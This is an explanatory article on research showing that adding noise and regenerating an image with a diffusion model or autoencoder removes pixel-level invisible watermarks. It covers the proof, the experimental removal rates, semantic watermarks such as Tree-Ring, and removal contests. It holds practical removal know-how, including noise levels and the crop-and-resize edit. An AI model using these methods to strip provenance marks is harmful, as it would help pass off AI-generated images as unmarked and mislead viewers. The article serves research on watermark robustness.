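# The proof by Zhao et al. that regeneration removes invisible image watermarks

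## How invisible watermarks work and how regeneration erases them

Anyone with an off-the-shelf image generator can erase many of the invisible watermarks now in use by adding random noise to a marked picture and having the generator rebuild it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in tests in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*. For watermarks that change the pixels only slightly, they also proved a limit on how well any detector can identify the watermark afterwards.

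Xuandong Zhao posted the first version of the paper, *Generative Autoencoders as Watermark Attackers* (2023), on the preprint server arXiv on 2 June 2023. He wrote it with Kexun Zhang, Yu-Xiang Wang and Lei Li, and its abstract mentioned experiments but no proof. That summer they took it to a workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Five more people joined for the final version, including the computer security researchers Christopher Kruegel and Giovanni Vigna. Zhao and colleagues presented it on 13 December 2024 at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. By then Zhao was at the University of California, Berkeley, Wang at UC San Diego and Li at Carnegie Mellon.

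An invisible watermark is a hidden signal in an image that people do not notice but a matching program, called the detector, can read. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), traces the name to thirteenth-century paper mills, which put wire patterns in their moulds to identify their sheets. Musicians, filmmakers and artists later used digital watermarks to prove ownership. The newest use is to flag AI-generated images, which several AI companies pledged to do in 2023. These images have become harder to recognise by eye because most no longer have the malformed hands that used to give them away. A watermark can identify them without such flaws because the maker adds the signal deliberately.

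### Hiding a string of bits in the pixels

To a computer, a colour picture is a long list of numbers, three brightness values for each pixel. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of them. A pixel-level watermark nudges many of these numbers by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that encodes a string of bits, so the marked image stays numerically close to the unmarked one. (Semantic watermarks instead change what the generator draws in the first place.)

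Early schemes wrote the pattern into the frequencies of the image. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, describe the spread-spectrum method of Cox and colleagues, which spreads a pseudo-random sequence over the components that matter most to how the image looks. Removing the mark was supposed to spoil the picture. That assumption was reasonable when people used filters to remove marks, but it looks weaker now that a generative model can repair the damage.

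Most newer schemes train a pair of neural networks together. In the recipe that Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, build on, an encoder takes an image x and a message and produces a faint overlay δ of the same size. The marked image is

x_w = x + αδ,

where α sets the strength of the overlay. An extractor then reads the message back. During training the researchers crop, compress or otherwise alter the image between the two networks, so that the pair settles on patterns that survive such handling.

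Google DeepMind runs a system of this general kind, which marks pictures after they are finished. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that it has marked more than ten billion images and video frames, and that a version for outside partners hides 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Their training goal is to minimise detection errors while keeping the marked image within a fixed perceptual distance of the original. A stronger mark or a longer message is easier to see, so designers have to trade visibility against robustness and capacity. Regeneration exploits the invisibility requirement, which limits how much a watermark can change the image.

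### Testing for the message

Noise and compression flip some bits, so a detector accepts an imperfect match. It counts how many extracted bits agree with the expected message and classifies the image as watermarked if the count reaches a threshold.

Zhao and colleagues use a message of 32 bits. If the image carries no watermark, the extractor still outputs 32 bits, but each agrees with the message only by luck, like a coin flip. About 16 will match. The chance that τ or more match is

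FPR(τ) = 2⁻³² × Σ C(32, j), summed over j from τ to 32,

where C(32, j) is the number of ways to choose which j bits agree. For τ = 22 this comes to 2.5%, for τ = 23 to 1.003% and for τ = 24 to 0.35%. A designer who will accept about one false alarm per hundred unmarked images therefore sets the threshold at 23.

The false positive rate is the fraction of unmarked images that the detector wrongly calls marked. The detection rate is the fraction of marked images that it finds. The detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every image also finds every watermark. Detection rates below assume a false positive rate of 1% unless stated otherwise.

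An attacker does not need to scramble the whole message. Ten wrong bits out of 32 leave 22 matches, one short of the threshold.

A false positive rate of 1% is lax for a real service. Fernandez and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a detector that works without watermarks could wrongly flag ten million images a day on a platform that receives a billion. For their own 48-bit messages, they require at least 41 matching bits, which keeps the false positive rate below one in a million. But a stricter threshold also helps the attacker, who then needs to change only eight of the 48 bits to escape detection. An attack that defeats a watermark at a false positive rate of 1% therefore also defeats it at a stricter one.

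The coin-flip assumption also needs checking in practice. Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits their extractor read from unmarked images were correlated and heavily biased, and they had to add a correction before the formula applied. Gowal and colleagues drop the assumption and set thresholds using a held-out collection of marked and unmarked images. The gap between predicted and measured false-positive rates can be large. When Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the built-in detector of TrustMark, an openly available scheme, on unmarked images, it wrongly flagged 5.9% to 15.3% of them, depending on the variant. They advise users to test for the specific message they expect.

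### Measuring how close two images are

"Numerically close" has an exact meaning here. Take two images as lists of n numbers, subtract one list from the other, square each difference, add up the squares and take the square root. The result is the Euclidean distance:

‖x − x_w‖ = √( Σ (x_i − x_w,i)² ).

The watermark size, Δ, is the largest such distance that a scheme allows between the marked and the unmarked image.

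Engineers more often quote the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which carries the same information in decibels. With brightness values scaled to run from 0 to 1,

PSNR = −10 × log₁₀(MSE),

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the squared Euclidean distance divided by n. Higher means closer. Suppose a watermark shifts every value in a 512 by 512 picture by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The Euclidean distance is then about 3.5 and the PSNR about 48 decibels. Each drop of 10 decibels multiplies the distance by a little over three.

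Neither number is a good measure of what people see. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can sharply lower its PSNR though no viewer would notice, while a faint regular pattern in a clear sky may score well and still be visible. Gowal and colleagues use PSNR mostly to compare candidate models and rely on people to judge whether a watermark is invisible. In their internal trials, team members saw the marked and unmarked versions side by side, and the goal was for them to pick the marked one about half the time, as if guessing. The weakness of PSNR also matters for attacks, because a rebuilt image can look right and still differ from the marked one at almost every pixel.

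### Corrupting the image or cleaning it

Zhao and colleagues sort the older removal attacks into destructive and constructive ones.

A destructive attack damages the image in order to destroy the watermark before the image becomes unusable. Examples include JPEG compression, changes of brightness or contrast, and added noise. Designers train watermarks to survive these same alterations. Gowal and colleagues evaluate SynthID on 30 basic transformations, including rotations, flips and several kinds of noise, and Kazempourradi and colleagues use 32 across their tests of image, audio and video watermarks. To remove a well-trained watermark this way, an attacker has to damage the image until it is no longer worth having. High scores on such tests measure how well a watermark survives ordinary use, as Kazempourradi and colleagues say of their own, but not how well it resists someone trying to remove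 it.

A constructive attack treats the watermark as noise added to a clean image and tries to remove it by blurring or with a denoising algorithm. Blurring removes fine detail along with the watermark. Denoisers are designed to remove random grain, but a learned watermark is not random. It can consist of broad, structured patterns that a denoiser keeps because they resemble image content.

Cleaning has a deeper weakness because a blur or a classical denoiser always gives the same output for the same input. If the marked and unmarked images differ slightly before cleaning, they will usually differ slightly afterward, and someone who knows the procedure could build a new detector for the remaining difference. Enough random noise, however, can turn a marked and an unmarked image into the same noisy image, and then no detector can tell which one it came from. The drawback of adding noise has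 always been that it damages the picture.

### Adding noise and rebuilding

A regeneration attack uses noise to destroy the mark and a reconstruction step to rescue the picture. In symbols,

x̂ = A( φ(x_w) + ε ), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here x_w is the marked image and x̂ is the output image. The function φ turns the marked image into a representation, which is also a list of numbers. The random noise ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I), which means that every number in the list gets its own independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, the noise level. A is any procedure that turns a noisy representation into a clean-looking image.

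The simplest choice of φ is the identity, which means adding noise directly to the pixels and using an ordinary denoiser as A. This damages the image considerably. A detector combines evidence from hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so the noise must be far larger than the watermark at any single pixel to hide it. That much noise leaves an ordinary denoiser little information for restoring the image. Generative models do better because they have learned what images look like.

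A variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a pair of networks. Its encoder compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent, and its decoder expands the latent back into an image. In the attack, the encoder serves as φ and the decoder as A. A VAE suits the attack because compression has to discard something, and a faint overlay that contributes nothing to the visible content is likely to be lost. VAE training also adds random noise to the latents, so the decoder learns to produce sensible images from slightly wrong ones.

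Fernandez (2025) explains in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* that a diffusion model learns to produce images by removing noise step by step. In training, it gets images with varying amounts of added noise and learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and works through all the steps. The attack starts partway through this process, adding a moderate amount of noise to the marked image and having the model carry out only the remaining steps. The added noise leaves the broad layout intact but destroys fine detail. The model fills in new detail that is typical of such pictures, and nothing in the process directs it to restore the watermark.

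Stable Diffusion, the openly available model in the 2023 experiments, combines both ideas, since it runs the diffusion process on the latents of a VAE. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels the latent has 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the picture. Diffusion models also shrink the latent a little as they add noise. If a share a of the latent's squared magnitude remains at the chosen point, the step is equivalent, up to rescaling, to adding noise with

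σ = √( (1 − a) / a ),

and the general formula covers this case as well. When half remains, σ is 1.

The noise level, σ, determines how much the output differs from the marked image. When σ is near zero, the output is almost identical and keeps the watermark, but when σ is very large, the output is a good-looking picture of something else. The attack is useful only if some level in between removes the watermark and preserves the picture, and whether one exists depends on the watermark. The attack doesn't require training a model for the purpose. *Generative Autoencoders as Watermark Attackers* reported in June 2023 that Stable Diffusion, as released, removed most watermarks and did so better than existing attacks.

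### What the attacker has to work with

Zhao and colleagues assume a weak attacker, who has only the watermarked image and the ability to run existing generative models. The attacker does not have the unmarked original, does not know the watermarking scheme or its secret key, and cannot submit images to the detector. The goal is to produce an image that the detector classifies as unmarked and that still looks like the watermarked one.

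Many other attacks require more access than regeneration does. Gowal and colleagues list attackers who have the detector's internal weights, can query it, or hold matching pairs of marked and unmarked images. These attackers use that access to compute small, targeted changes that fool the detector. A company can make such attacks harder by keeping its models private and limiting queries, but those measures do little against regeneration, which doesn't use the company's system. Gowal and colleagues include regeneration among the tools they defend against and say they ensured robustness to weak off-the-shelf versions, such as those that use VAEs. For a privately held system, they aim to make attacks without inside access too expensive to run at scale.

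Regeneration removes watermarks but does not help an attacker forge them, for instance to make a genuine photograph pass as AI-generated. Under these assumptions, the attacker also lacks access to the detector, so they must choose the noise level without being able to check whether the watermark is gone.

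## What the proof guarantees and what the experiments showed

An attacker who cannot query the detector can use a theorem by Zhao and colleagues to judge how much noise is enough. The theorem gives a minimum error rate for every possible detector, based on the watermark size Δ, the noise level σ and the stretch factor L. L is the distance between the marked and unmarked images after the attacker turns both into latents, divided by their distance as pixels. If the two images are 9 apart as pixels and 3 apart as latents, L is one third. If the attacker adds noise directly to the pixels, L is 1.

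### A floor under every detector's errors

Write ε₁ for the false positive rate. After the attack, any detector misses at least this share of the marked images:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ ).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since 99% of the curve lies below 2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. "Certified removal" means a proven lower bound of this kind.

Zhao and colleagues plot the case L = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ, where LΔ/σ is 0.86. At a false positive rate of 1%, any detector must miss at least Φ(2.33 − 0.86), or about 93%, of the marked images. The best possible detector therefore finds about 7% of them, compared with 1% for a program that flags one image in a hundred at random.

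The minimum miss rate drops quickly with less noise. At σ = Δ/2 it is 63%, and at σ = Δ/4 it is about 5%, so the theorem no longer rules out a detector that finds 95% of the marked images. A stricter false positive rate raises the minimum. If a service tolerates one false alarm in a million, a detector must miss at least 77% of the marked images even at σ = Δ/4.

Certified removal can still leave a trace. At σ = 1.16Δ, a detector that makes both kinds of error equally often could be right two times in three. The guarantee also covers only one image at a time. If someone regenerates 25 images with the same kind of watermark and a detector can judge them as a batch, LΔ/σ grows by a factor of √25, and the floor falls from 93% for one image to about 2% for the batch.

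### Why no detector can do better

A hypothetical detector's designer has both the unmarked image and the marked one, and the detector only has to decide which of the two the attacker started from. No real detector has this much information, so any limit on this one applies to all of them.

The attack turns each image into a point and adds noise, which gives two bell-shaped clouds of the same width σ with centres at most LΔ apart. The clouds differ only along the line that joins their centres. Dividing by σ therefore leaves a one-dimensional problem: someone draws a single number from a bell curve centred either on 0 or on LΔ/σ, and the designer must say which. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best test is to answer "marked" when the number exceeds a threshold. Keeping false positives at ε₁ puts the threshold at Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁), and the share of marked cases below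 it is the formula above. (The proof in the paper's appendix prints σ² in several places where σ belongs. The theorem itself is correct.)

The detector receives the rebuilt picture instead of the noisy latent, but this cannot make detection easier, because anyone with the latent could run the reconstruction and then apply the detector. If a detector's error on rebuilt pictures fell below the floor, this procedure would outperform the best possible test on latents, which is a contradiction. The guarantee therefore holds for any reconstruction method, whether a classical denoiser or a diffusion model.

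The argument comes from differential privacy, where statisticians add noise to a result to hide whether a particular person's record was in the database. Here the marked image corresponds to the database with that record, and the unmarked image to the database without it. The formula comes from Gaussian differential privacy, a later refinement by Dong, Roth and Su.

### Whether the picture survives

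An attacker could satisfy the removal theorem by returning pure static, so Zhao and colleagues prove another theorem about quality. Take a model that can denoise the unmarked image: given a noisy version at level σ, it returns a picture within some distance ξ of the original, except with probability δ. Given the noisy marked image instead, it also lands within ξ of the unmarked original, except with probability at most

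Φ( Φ⁻¹(δ) + LΔ/σ ).

Regeneration adds noise to an image's embedding, which makes watermarked and unwatermarked images harder to tell apart, so no detector can treat them very differently. Zhao et al. state the resulting limit on detection as a minimum over a free parameter, and the figures here are the values of that minimum. Let Δ be the distance between the original and watermarked images, σ the noise level, and L a bound on how much the embedding stretches that distance. With L = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked images can detect at most 7% of watermarked ones after regeneration. At σ = Δ/4 the limit rises to 95%, which is of little practical use as a guarantee, although less noise preserves the image better.

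The quality guarantee depends mostly on how well the model can denoise the unmarked image at that noise level. The theorem carries that quality over to the regenerated image, whether it is good or bad. Zhao and colleagues concede that worst-case guarantees for deep networks are usually intractable, so someone has to check the quality on actual images.

### How much noise the guarantee needs

The definition of PSNR lets us convert 1.16Δ into visible noise, which Zhao and colleagues do not do. For a watermark with a PSNR of 40 decibels on a 512 by 512 colour picture, with brightness running from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is 0.0001 over 786,432 values, so Δ is about 8.9. An attacker who works directly on the pixels must then add independent noise to every value, with σ at about 10.3. That is about ten times the range from black to white, and no denoiser could recover the picture.

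Three of the four watermarks in the 2024 tests are about this size, at 39 to 42 decibels on photographs, so the guarantee is useful only if the encoder shrinks the watermark greatly. The strongest diffusion attack in those tests used σ = 0.57. For a 93% floor at that σ, the marked and unmarked latents can be at most 0.49 apart, which requires an L of about 0.055.

The encoder should shrink the watermark somewhat. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a watermark made of random grain, spread evenly over the pixels, and an encoder that projects the picture onto a smaller space. For Stable Diffusion's 16,384 latent numbers, this would make L about 0.14 and the latent distance about 1.3. The floor would then be 53% at σ = 0.57 and less than 1% at σ = 0.25, the level in their 2023 tests. Real encoders and watermarks differ from this example, so L could be higher or lower.

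For a neural encoder, L has to be measured for each pair of original and watermarked images, and Zhao and colleagues give no useful bound on it. They think a uniform bound exists but might be far above 1. Measuring L requires the unmarked original, which the attacker in their scenario does not have. A researcher with both images can therefore certify that the watermark was removed, but the attacker usually can't.

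Zhao et al. give a bound for one simple encoder, a filter that keeps only the k lowest frequencies of an image with n pixels. They claim that L is at most √(k/n). This is right on average for evenly spread noise but not in general, because a watermark that lies entirely in the frequencies the filter keeps passes through unchanged, with L = 1.

The paper's plots do not show how large L is in practice. One compares the theorem with the real DwtDctSvd detector on 500 photographs, using L = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ. If Δ were the pixel distance on a 0-to-1 scale, σ would be about 11 for 512-by-512-pixel pictures, twenty times the highest level listed for the experiments. The plot's Δ may instead be a distance between latents, which would already include the shrinkage, but the caption does not define it. Another chart shows pixel distances on an axis up to 150 and latent distances on one up to 4, also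 without units. Dividing one by the other to get L, or comparing either with σ, would be unreliable without knowing the scale.

### Success without a certificate

Attacks work at noise levels far below what the theorem requires because real detectors are much weaker than the ideal one in the proof. The ideal detector has access to both candidate images and uses every number in the latent optimally. A real one has to extract a message from a new image, using a network trained on crops and compression, and a modest disturbance in the wrong place is enough to make it fail. In the DwtDctSvd plot, the real detector does worse than the theoretical limit, as any detector must if the theorem's premises hold. This is consistent with the theorem but is weak evidence about how close a better detector could come to the limit.

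An attacker who uses little noise may beat the current detector, but the watermark's owner could later build a better one, for example by training it on regenerated images, and apply it to pictures the attacker has already posted. A low detection rate in an experiment doesn't rule this out, as certified removal would, up to the stated error rates.

Zhao and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly cover the autoencoder version of the attack, because the amount of noise an autoencoder adds depends on the image. In the extreme case, it could add noise to unmarked images and none to marked ones, so the noise would reveal which images were marked. An attacker can restore the guarantee by adding a fixed amount of extra noise, but the experiments used the autoencoders without it.

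The other caveat is that someone could design a watermark to resist the encoder. Neural networks overreact to certain tiny, carefully chosen changes in an image. A designer could base the watermark on such a change, so that the encoder magnifies it and L rises well above 1. The watermark would then better withstand attacks that use that kind of encoder, though not attacks that add noise directly to the pixels. For every existing watermark that Zhao and colleagues examined, the encoder substantially reduced the difference between the original and watermarked images.

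### What the attacks removed

For the version of August 2023, Zhao and colleagues took 500 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard research collection, and 500 pictures that users had made with Stable Diffusion. They tested five watermarks:

- DwtDctSvd, a hand-designed frequency method and Stable Diffusion's default
- RivaGAN, a trained pair of networks that Stable Diffusion also uses
- SSL, which hides the message in the features that a pre-trained network extracts
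- StegaStamp, whose designers trained it to survive heavy distortion
- Stable Signature, which builds the mark into the generator's decoder

The diffusion attack ran at a single setting, σ = 0.25. The table gives the percentage of watermarked images that the detector still found, first for photographs and then for generated images. Stable Signature can only mark images it generates, so its first figure is for images made from the photographs' captions.

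| Watermark | Diffusion | Autoencoder (Bmshj2018) | Autoencoder (Cheng2020) | Classical denoiser (BM3D) | JPEG, quality 50 | Rotation by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDctSvd | 1.6 / 9.4 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 1.6 / 2.6 | 9.0 / 19.0 | 39.8 / 48.8 | 0 / 0 |
| RivaGAN | 1.8 / 1.0 | 6.2 / 4.0 | 5.8 / 3.6 | 97.8 / 80.0 | 98.2 / 81.6 | 0 / 0 |
| SSL | 15.2 / 5.2 | 14.2 / 9.4 | 15.4 / 12.4 | 22.6 / 19.2 | 80.0 / 61.6 | 100 / 98.6 |
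| StegaStamp | 99.2 / 99.0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0.2 / 0.6 |
| Stable Signature | 0 / 0.2 | 24.8 / 20.2 | 44.2 / 33.4 | 95.2 / 93.8 | 96.6 / 93.8 | 0 / 0 |

Regeneration succeeded most clearly against RivaGAN, removing 93–99% of its marks. Zhao and colleagues reported that the other attacks removed no more than 3%. That is right for photographs if rotation is excluded. On generated images, JPEG compression removed 18% and the classical denoiser 20%, so regeneration's advantage there is smaller than the 3% figure suggests. A quarter turn removed every RivaGAN mark in both sets, but excluding rotation is defensible because a detector can easily turn the picture back before reading it.

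We can learn little about regeneration from DwtDctSvd, because almost anything breaks it. Changing the brightness alone removed 87% of its marks. The diffusion attack erased practically all of Stable Signature's marks, while the autoencoders left between a fifth and almost half. The diffusion attack probably did better because it decodes the picture again with an ordinary Stable Diffusion decoder, which replaces the component that wrote the mark. Zhao and colleagues summarised the results as over 90% removal for four of the five watermarks, which overstates how well the autoencoders removed Stable Signature and how well all three attacks removed SSL marks from photographs.

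Regeneration removed only about 1% of StegaStamp's marks. *Generative Autoencoders as Watermark Attackers* had reported two months earlier that diffusion removed half of them. That test used 100 photographs, a different release of Stable Diffusion and a score for whole messages, so the two results are hard to compare. StegaStamp trades invisibility for durability. At a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.5 decibels, it changes pixel values nearly four times as much as a 40-decibel mark does, and leaves noticeable blur.

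For the 2024 version, Zhao and colleagues dropped Stable Signature, rotation and BM3D from the comparison and varied the strength of every attack, with σ from 0.10 to 0.57. Regeneration now removed over 99% of the DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL marks. Only the diffusion attack removed StegaStamp marks, which had survived earlier tests, and it needed heavy noise that made the pictures worse. This fits the theory, in which a larger Δ requires a larger σ.

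In a later watermark-removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, the top five teams in each track removed watermarks from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping visual quality high, as Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*.

### The cost to the picture

Zhao and colleagues report removing 98% of RivaGAN marks while keeping the PSNR above 30 decibels relative to the originals. The 2023 diffusion attack scored lower, at about 26 decibels on RivaGAN photographs, but the team judged the visible differences negligible. The autoencoders scored higher but blurred the pictures, a fault that PSNR mostly does not reflect.

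Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSeal*, judged the attack's effect on image quality more harshly. They hide a QR code containing a digital signature in the image so that anyone can check who made it. The diffusion attack made the code unreadable, but it also lowered the PSNR from 35.6 to 23.2 decibels, leaving the image roughly four times as far from the original. SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.909. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this loss makes the stolen picture less valuable. However, they give these figures for a single example image, and a low PSNR does not necessarily mean visible damage.

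A picture's content probably matters more than the average score. *Generative Autoencoders as Watermark Attackers* includes examples of the diffusion attack failing on human faces, where people notice small errors, and on text, where a changed letter can change the meaning. An attacker with a fake news photograph would care about both. The failures came from a 2022 model, and newer generators draw faces and lettering much better, so the attack probably does less damage to them now.

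### From any invisible watermark to certain ones

In August 2023 Zhao and colleagues concluded that their attack was "able to remove any invisible watermark from images". In the 2024 version, they changed "any invisible watermark" to "certain invisible watermarks" in that sentence and referred to "pixel-level" watermarks in the abstract. The theorem hardly changed between versions. It always depended on Δ, which can be large even for a watermark that people overlook.

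The narrower wording is the accurate one, but the 2024 paper does not use it throughout. In a passage on defences, it still claims that the attack is guaranteed to remove "any pixel-based invisible watermarks". This is true in the sense that enough noise removes any watermark. But StegaStamp is a pixel-level watermark, and its resistance in the tests shows how much picture quality an attacker may have to give up.

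## Semantic watermarks as the proposed alternative

StegaStamp resists regeneration better than the other pixel-level watermarks because it changes the picture more, but this causes visible blur. Zhao and colleagues suggest making a much larger change that does no visible damage. Their removal theorem covers only watermarks within a distance Δ of the original and weakens as Δ grows, so it largely does not apply to a watermark that produces a different picture of the same subject.

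If a typical value differs by a quarter of the brightness range between the marked and unmarked pictures, then at 512 by 512 pixels the two pictures are roughly 222 apart, 25 times the distance for a 40-decibel watermark. With the same stretch factor, an attacker would need 25 times as much noise for the same guarantee, and the generator would probably return a picture of something else.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the idea with the prompt "an astronaut riding a horse in Zion National Park". The images with and without the watermark both show this scene but differ visibly in detail. The watermark is called "semantic" because it preserves the requested content, not because the generator hides a message in the meaning of the picture, for example by adding a particular object.

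### How Tree-Ring works

Zhao and colleagues tested one semantic watermark, Tree-Ring, which Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*. Tree-Ring hides the mark in the random noise that a diffusion model turns into a picture.

1. The model's owner applies a Fourier transform to the starting noise, which expresses it as a sum of waves. The owner overwrites the values for the lowest frequencies with a secret pattern, the key, and transforms the result back.
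2. The model generates a picture from this noise in the ordinary way, without any retraining.
3. To check a picture later, the owner runs generation backwards. This works because the sampling method, DDIM, adds no randomness along the way and its successive steps are nearly alike. At each step the model estimates the noise, and the owner adds it instead of removing it. The owner rarely knows the prompt and leaves it blank.
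4. The owner applies the Fourier transform to the recovered noise and compares it with the key.

The comparison is an average difference,

d = (1/|M|) × Σ |k_i − y_i|, summed over the positions i in M,

where M is the set of overwritten positions, |M| is their number, k is the key and y is the transform of the recovered noise. The owner classifies the picture as marked if d falls below a threshold.

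The name Tree-Ring comes from a version of the key whose values are constant along each of several concentric rings. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform, which leaves the rings unchanged. Wen and colleagues draw the ring values from a bell curve so that the altered noise stays close to ordinary noise.

The Tree-Ring key is in the lowest frequencies of the starting noise, and Wen and colleagues say it shows up as small changes in the layout of the scene. Regeneration keeps the layout, so it probably keeps much of the watermark too.

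### The test against regeneration

Zhao and colleagues generated images with Tree-Ring watermarks from photograph captions and from users' prompts, then ran eight attacks on them. The detector found at least 99.4% of the watermarks after every attack. After the diffusion attack, it found all of the watermarks in the images generated from captions and 99.8% of those in the images generated from users' prompts.

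However, Zhao et al. ran each attack at only one strength. The diffusion attack used 60 noise steps, or a σ of about 0.25, less than half the highest level they used on pixel-level watermarks. StegaStamp also survived 60 steps, so the test shows that Tree-Ring is more robust than the weaker pixel-level schemes, but not that it is more robust than StegaStamp, the strongest of them.

Wen and colleagues had reported much lower detection rates under stronger distortions. They rotated images by 75 degrees, cropped them heavily, multiplied their brightness by up to six and added noise five times as strong as in Zhao and colleagues' test. Averaged over clean images and six such manipulations, the ring version's detection rate was 69%, still well above RivaGAN's 45% and DwtDctSvd's 26%.

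Tree-Ring cannot mark an existing photograph, because the watermark must be added before the image is generated. A camera maker or news agency therefore could not use it on its own pictures. Detection also requires the generating model, so outsiders depend on the model's owner to check an image. Wen and colleagues left open whether a company could give every user a separate key. According to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), later work found that the detector has difficulty telling keys apart, so few keys are usable.

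### Two meanings of "invisible"

Zhao and colleagues call Tree-Ring a "visible" watermark, while Wen and colleagues call it "truly invisible". They agree about the pictures but use different tests of visibility. Zhao and colleagues compare the marked picture with the one the model would have made without the key, and the two differ greatly. Wen and colleagues point out that a viewer never sees the unmarked picture, so the marked one looks like just one of the many pictures the prompt could have produced.

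The second standard concerns distributions, and requires that no one can tell a collection of marked images from a collection of unmarked ones. A watermark can meet either standard without meeting the other. Swapping one well-shuffled deck of cards for another changes every hand, but the players cannot tell from their cards. By contrast, a pixel-level watermark barely changes the picture but leaves a regularity that a program can learn.

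Whether an observer can notice a semantic watermark can also depend on how many images they have. *An undetectable watermark for generative image models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) gives the example of Gaussian Shading, another semantic scheme, which takes all the starting noise for a given key from one fixed region. A single marked image is statistically ordinary, but images made with the same key resemble one another too much. When Gunn and colleagues repeatedly asked for a rose breaking through ice, the flower appeared in the same place every time.

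Tree-Ring does not meet the distribution standard either. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) reports that Tree-Ring images share a faint ripple pattern, and that someone who pools many of them can see the pattern clearly and use it to remove or forge the watermark. Gunn and colleagues trained a network to recognise Tree-Ring marks, then removed them with little effect on image quality. Both attacks need a collection of marked images, which an ordinary customer of an image service could gather. A watermark that moves an image far from the original is protected against regeneration, but someone who has learned its pattern can still remove it.

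### A starting noise that looks random

Gunn and colleagues wanted a watermark that nobody without the key could recognise from any realistic number of images. Xuandong Zhao, who led the work on regeneration, is one of the three, and they published the scheme at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Like Tree-Ring, it changes only the starting noise. It leaves the size of each random number alone and chooses the sign:

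z_i = c_i × |y_i|.

Here y_i is an ordinary random draw, and c_i is +1 or −1. In ordinary noise, each sign is random, like a coin flip. If the sequence c also looks like coin flips to anyone without the key, the starting noise looks ordinary to them, and so does every picture the model makes from it.

The signs come from a pseudorandom error-correcting code, a cryptographic tool that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had introduced earlier in 2024. The key contains a secret list of checks. In the version that Gunn and colleagues mostly tested, each check specifies three positions and the product, +1 or −1, that their signs should have. Their settings give about 15,800 checks. An unmarked image passes about half of them by chance, while a marked image passes more.

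The scheme tolerates errors because it needs only a surplus of passes. If each recovered sign is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the share of checks passed exceeds the share failed by roughly

(1 − 2p)³.

Running generation backwards recovers about 90% of the signs from an untouched image. The image then passes about three-quarters of the checks, a surplus of about 51%. Chance alone produces a surplus or deficit of around 0.8%, so the detector has a wide margin.

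### What "undetectable" covers

"Undetectable" means that no efficient program without the key can tell marked images from unmarked ones, even if it can request many images and choose each prompt based on earlier results. The owner can still detect the watermark with the key. Undetectability also means that the watermark cannot noticeably lower any quality score that a computer can calculate efficiently, because a program could then use that score to detect the watermark without the key.

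Gunn and colleagues prove that their watermark is undetectable, assuming that a certain problem about noisy equations is hard to solve. They also prove that the false positive rate for any image made independently of the key stays below the limit the owner sets. They support the claim that the watermark survives editing with experiments rather than a comparable proof.

The proof of undetectability does not fully cover the version in those experiments. With three positions per check, an outsider could find one of the secret checks by brute force in about 270 million steps. Gunn and colleagues say that seven positions would be more secure, and that the detector still works at seven on unedited images. But the exponent in the surplus formula then rises from three to seven. If an edit makes 34% of the signs wrong, the surplus is about 3% with three positions but only 0.03% with seven, far too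 small to distinguish from chance variation. They used three because it is more robust, and they warn against relying on the scheme where secrecy is critical.

In practice the weaker version is hard to detect. Gunn and colleagues trained a classifier for each scheme on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. The classifiers learned to recognise all the other watermarks perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images with Gunn and colleagues' watermark.

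In their robustness tests, they measured picture quality with FID, a score of how much a set of images differs statistically from a reference set (lower is better). Their marked images scored about 64 before any attack. No attack in the main comparison, including regeneration, brought the detection rate below 99% while keeping FID under 70. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the detection rate to 94% but left the pictures noticeably blurred. They separately report a stronger attack that requires knowledge of the generator's autoencoder. Their attacks did not include cropping, resizing or rotation.

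### A contest and a simple edit

"Erasing the Invisible", the removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, tested watermarks more broadly. Ding and colleagues counted 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), each of the two tracks had 300 marked images. Contestants in one track knew the watermarking algorithm but not its settings, and those in the other knew neither. Contestants could also check their scores up to five times a day, while the attacker in Zhao and colleagues' scenario gets no such feedback.

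The organisers set the detector's false positive rate at 0.1%, which makes removal somewhat easier than at the usual 1%. The contest included at least one pixel-level scheme, StegaStamp (*Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm*, 2025). The top teams' removal rate of at least 89% covers all the watermarks together, so it does not measure how often semantic watermarks fail.

The evidence against Gunn and colleagues' scheme is more direct. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) first tried noise, blur, colour shifts and heavy compression. These made at most 34% of the signs wrong, and the watermark was always detectable. They then cropped a narrow border off each image and enlarged the rest to the original size. The picture looked the same, but close to half of the recovered signs were wrong, and the watermark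 was unreadable in every one of more than a thousand cases.

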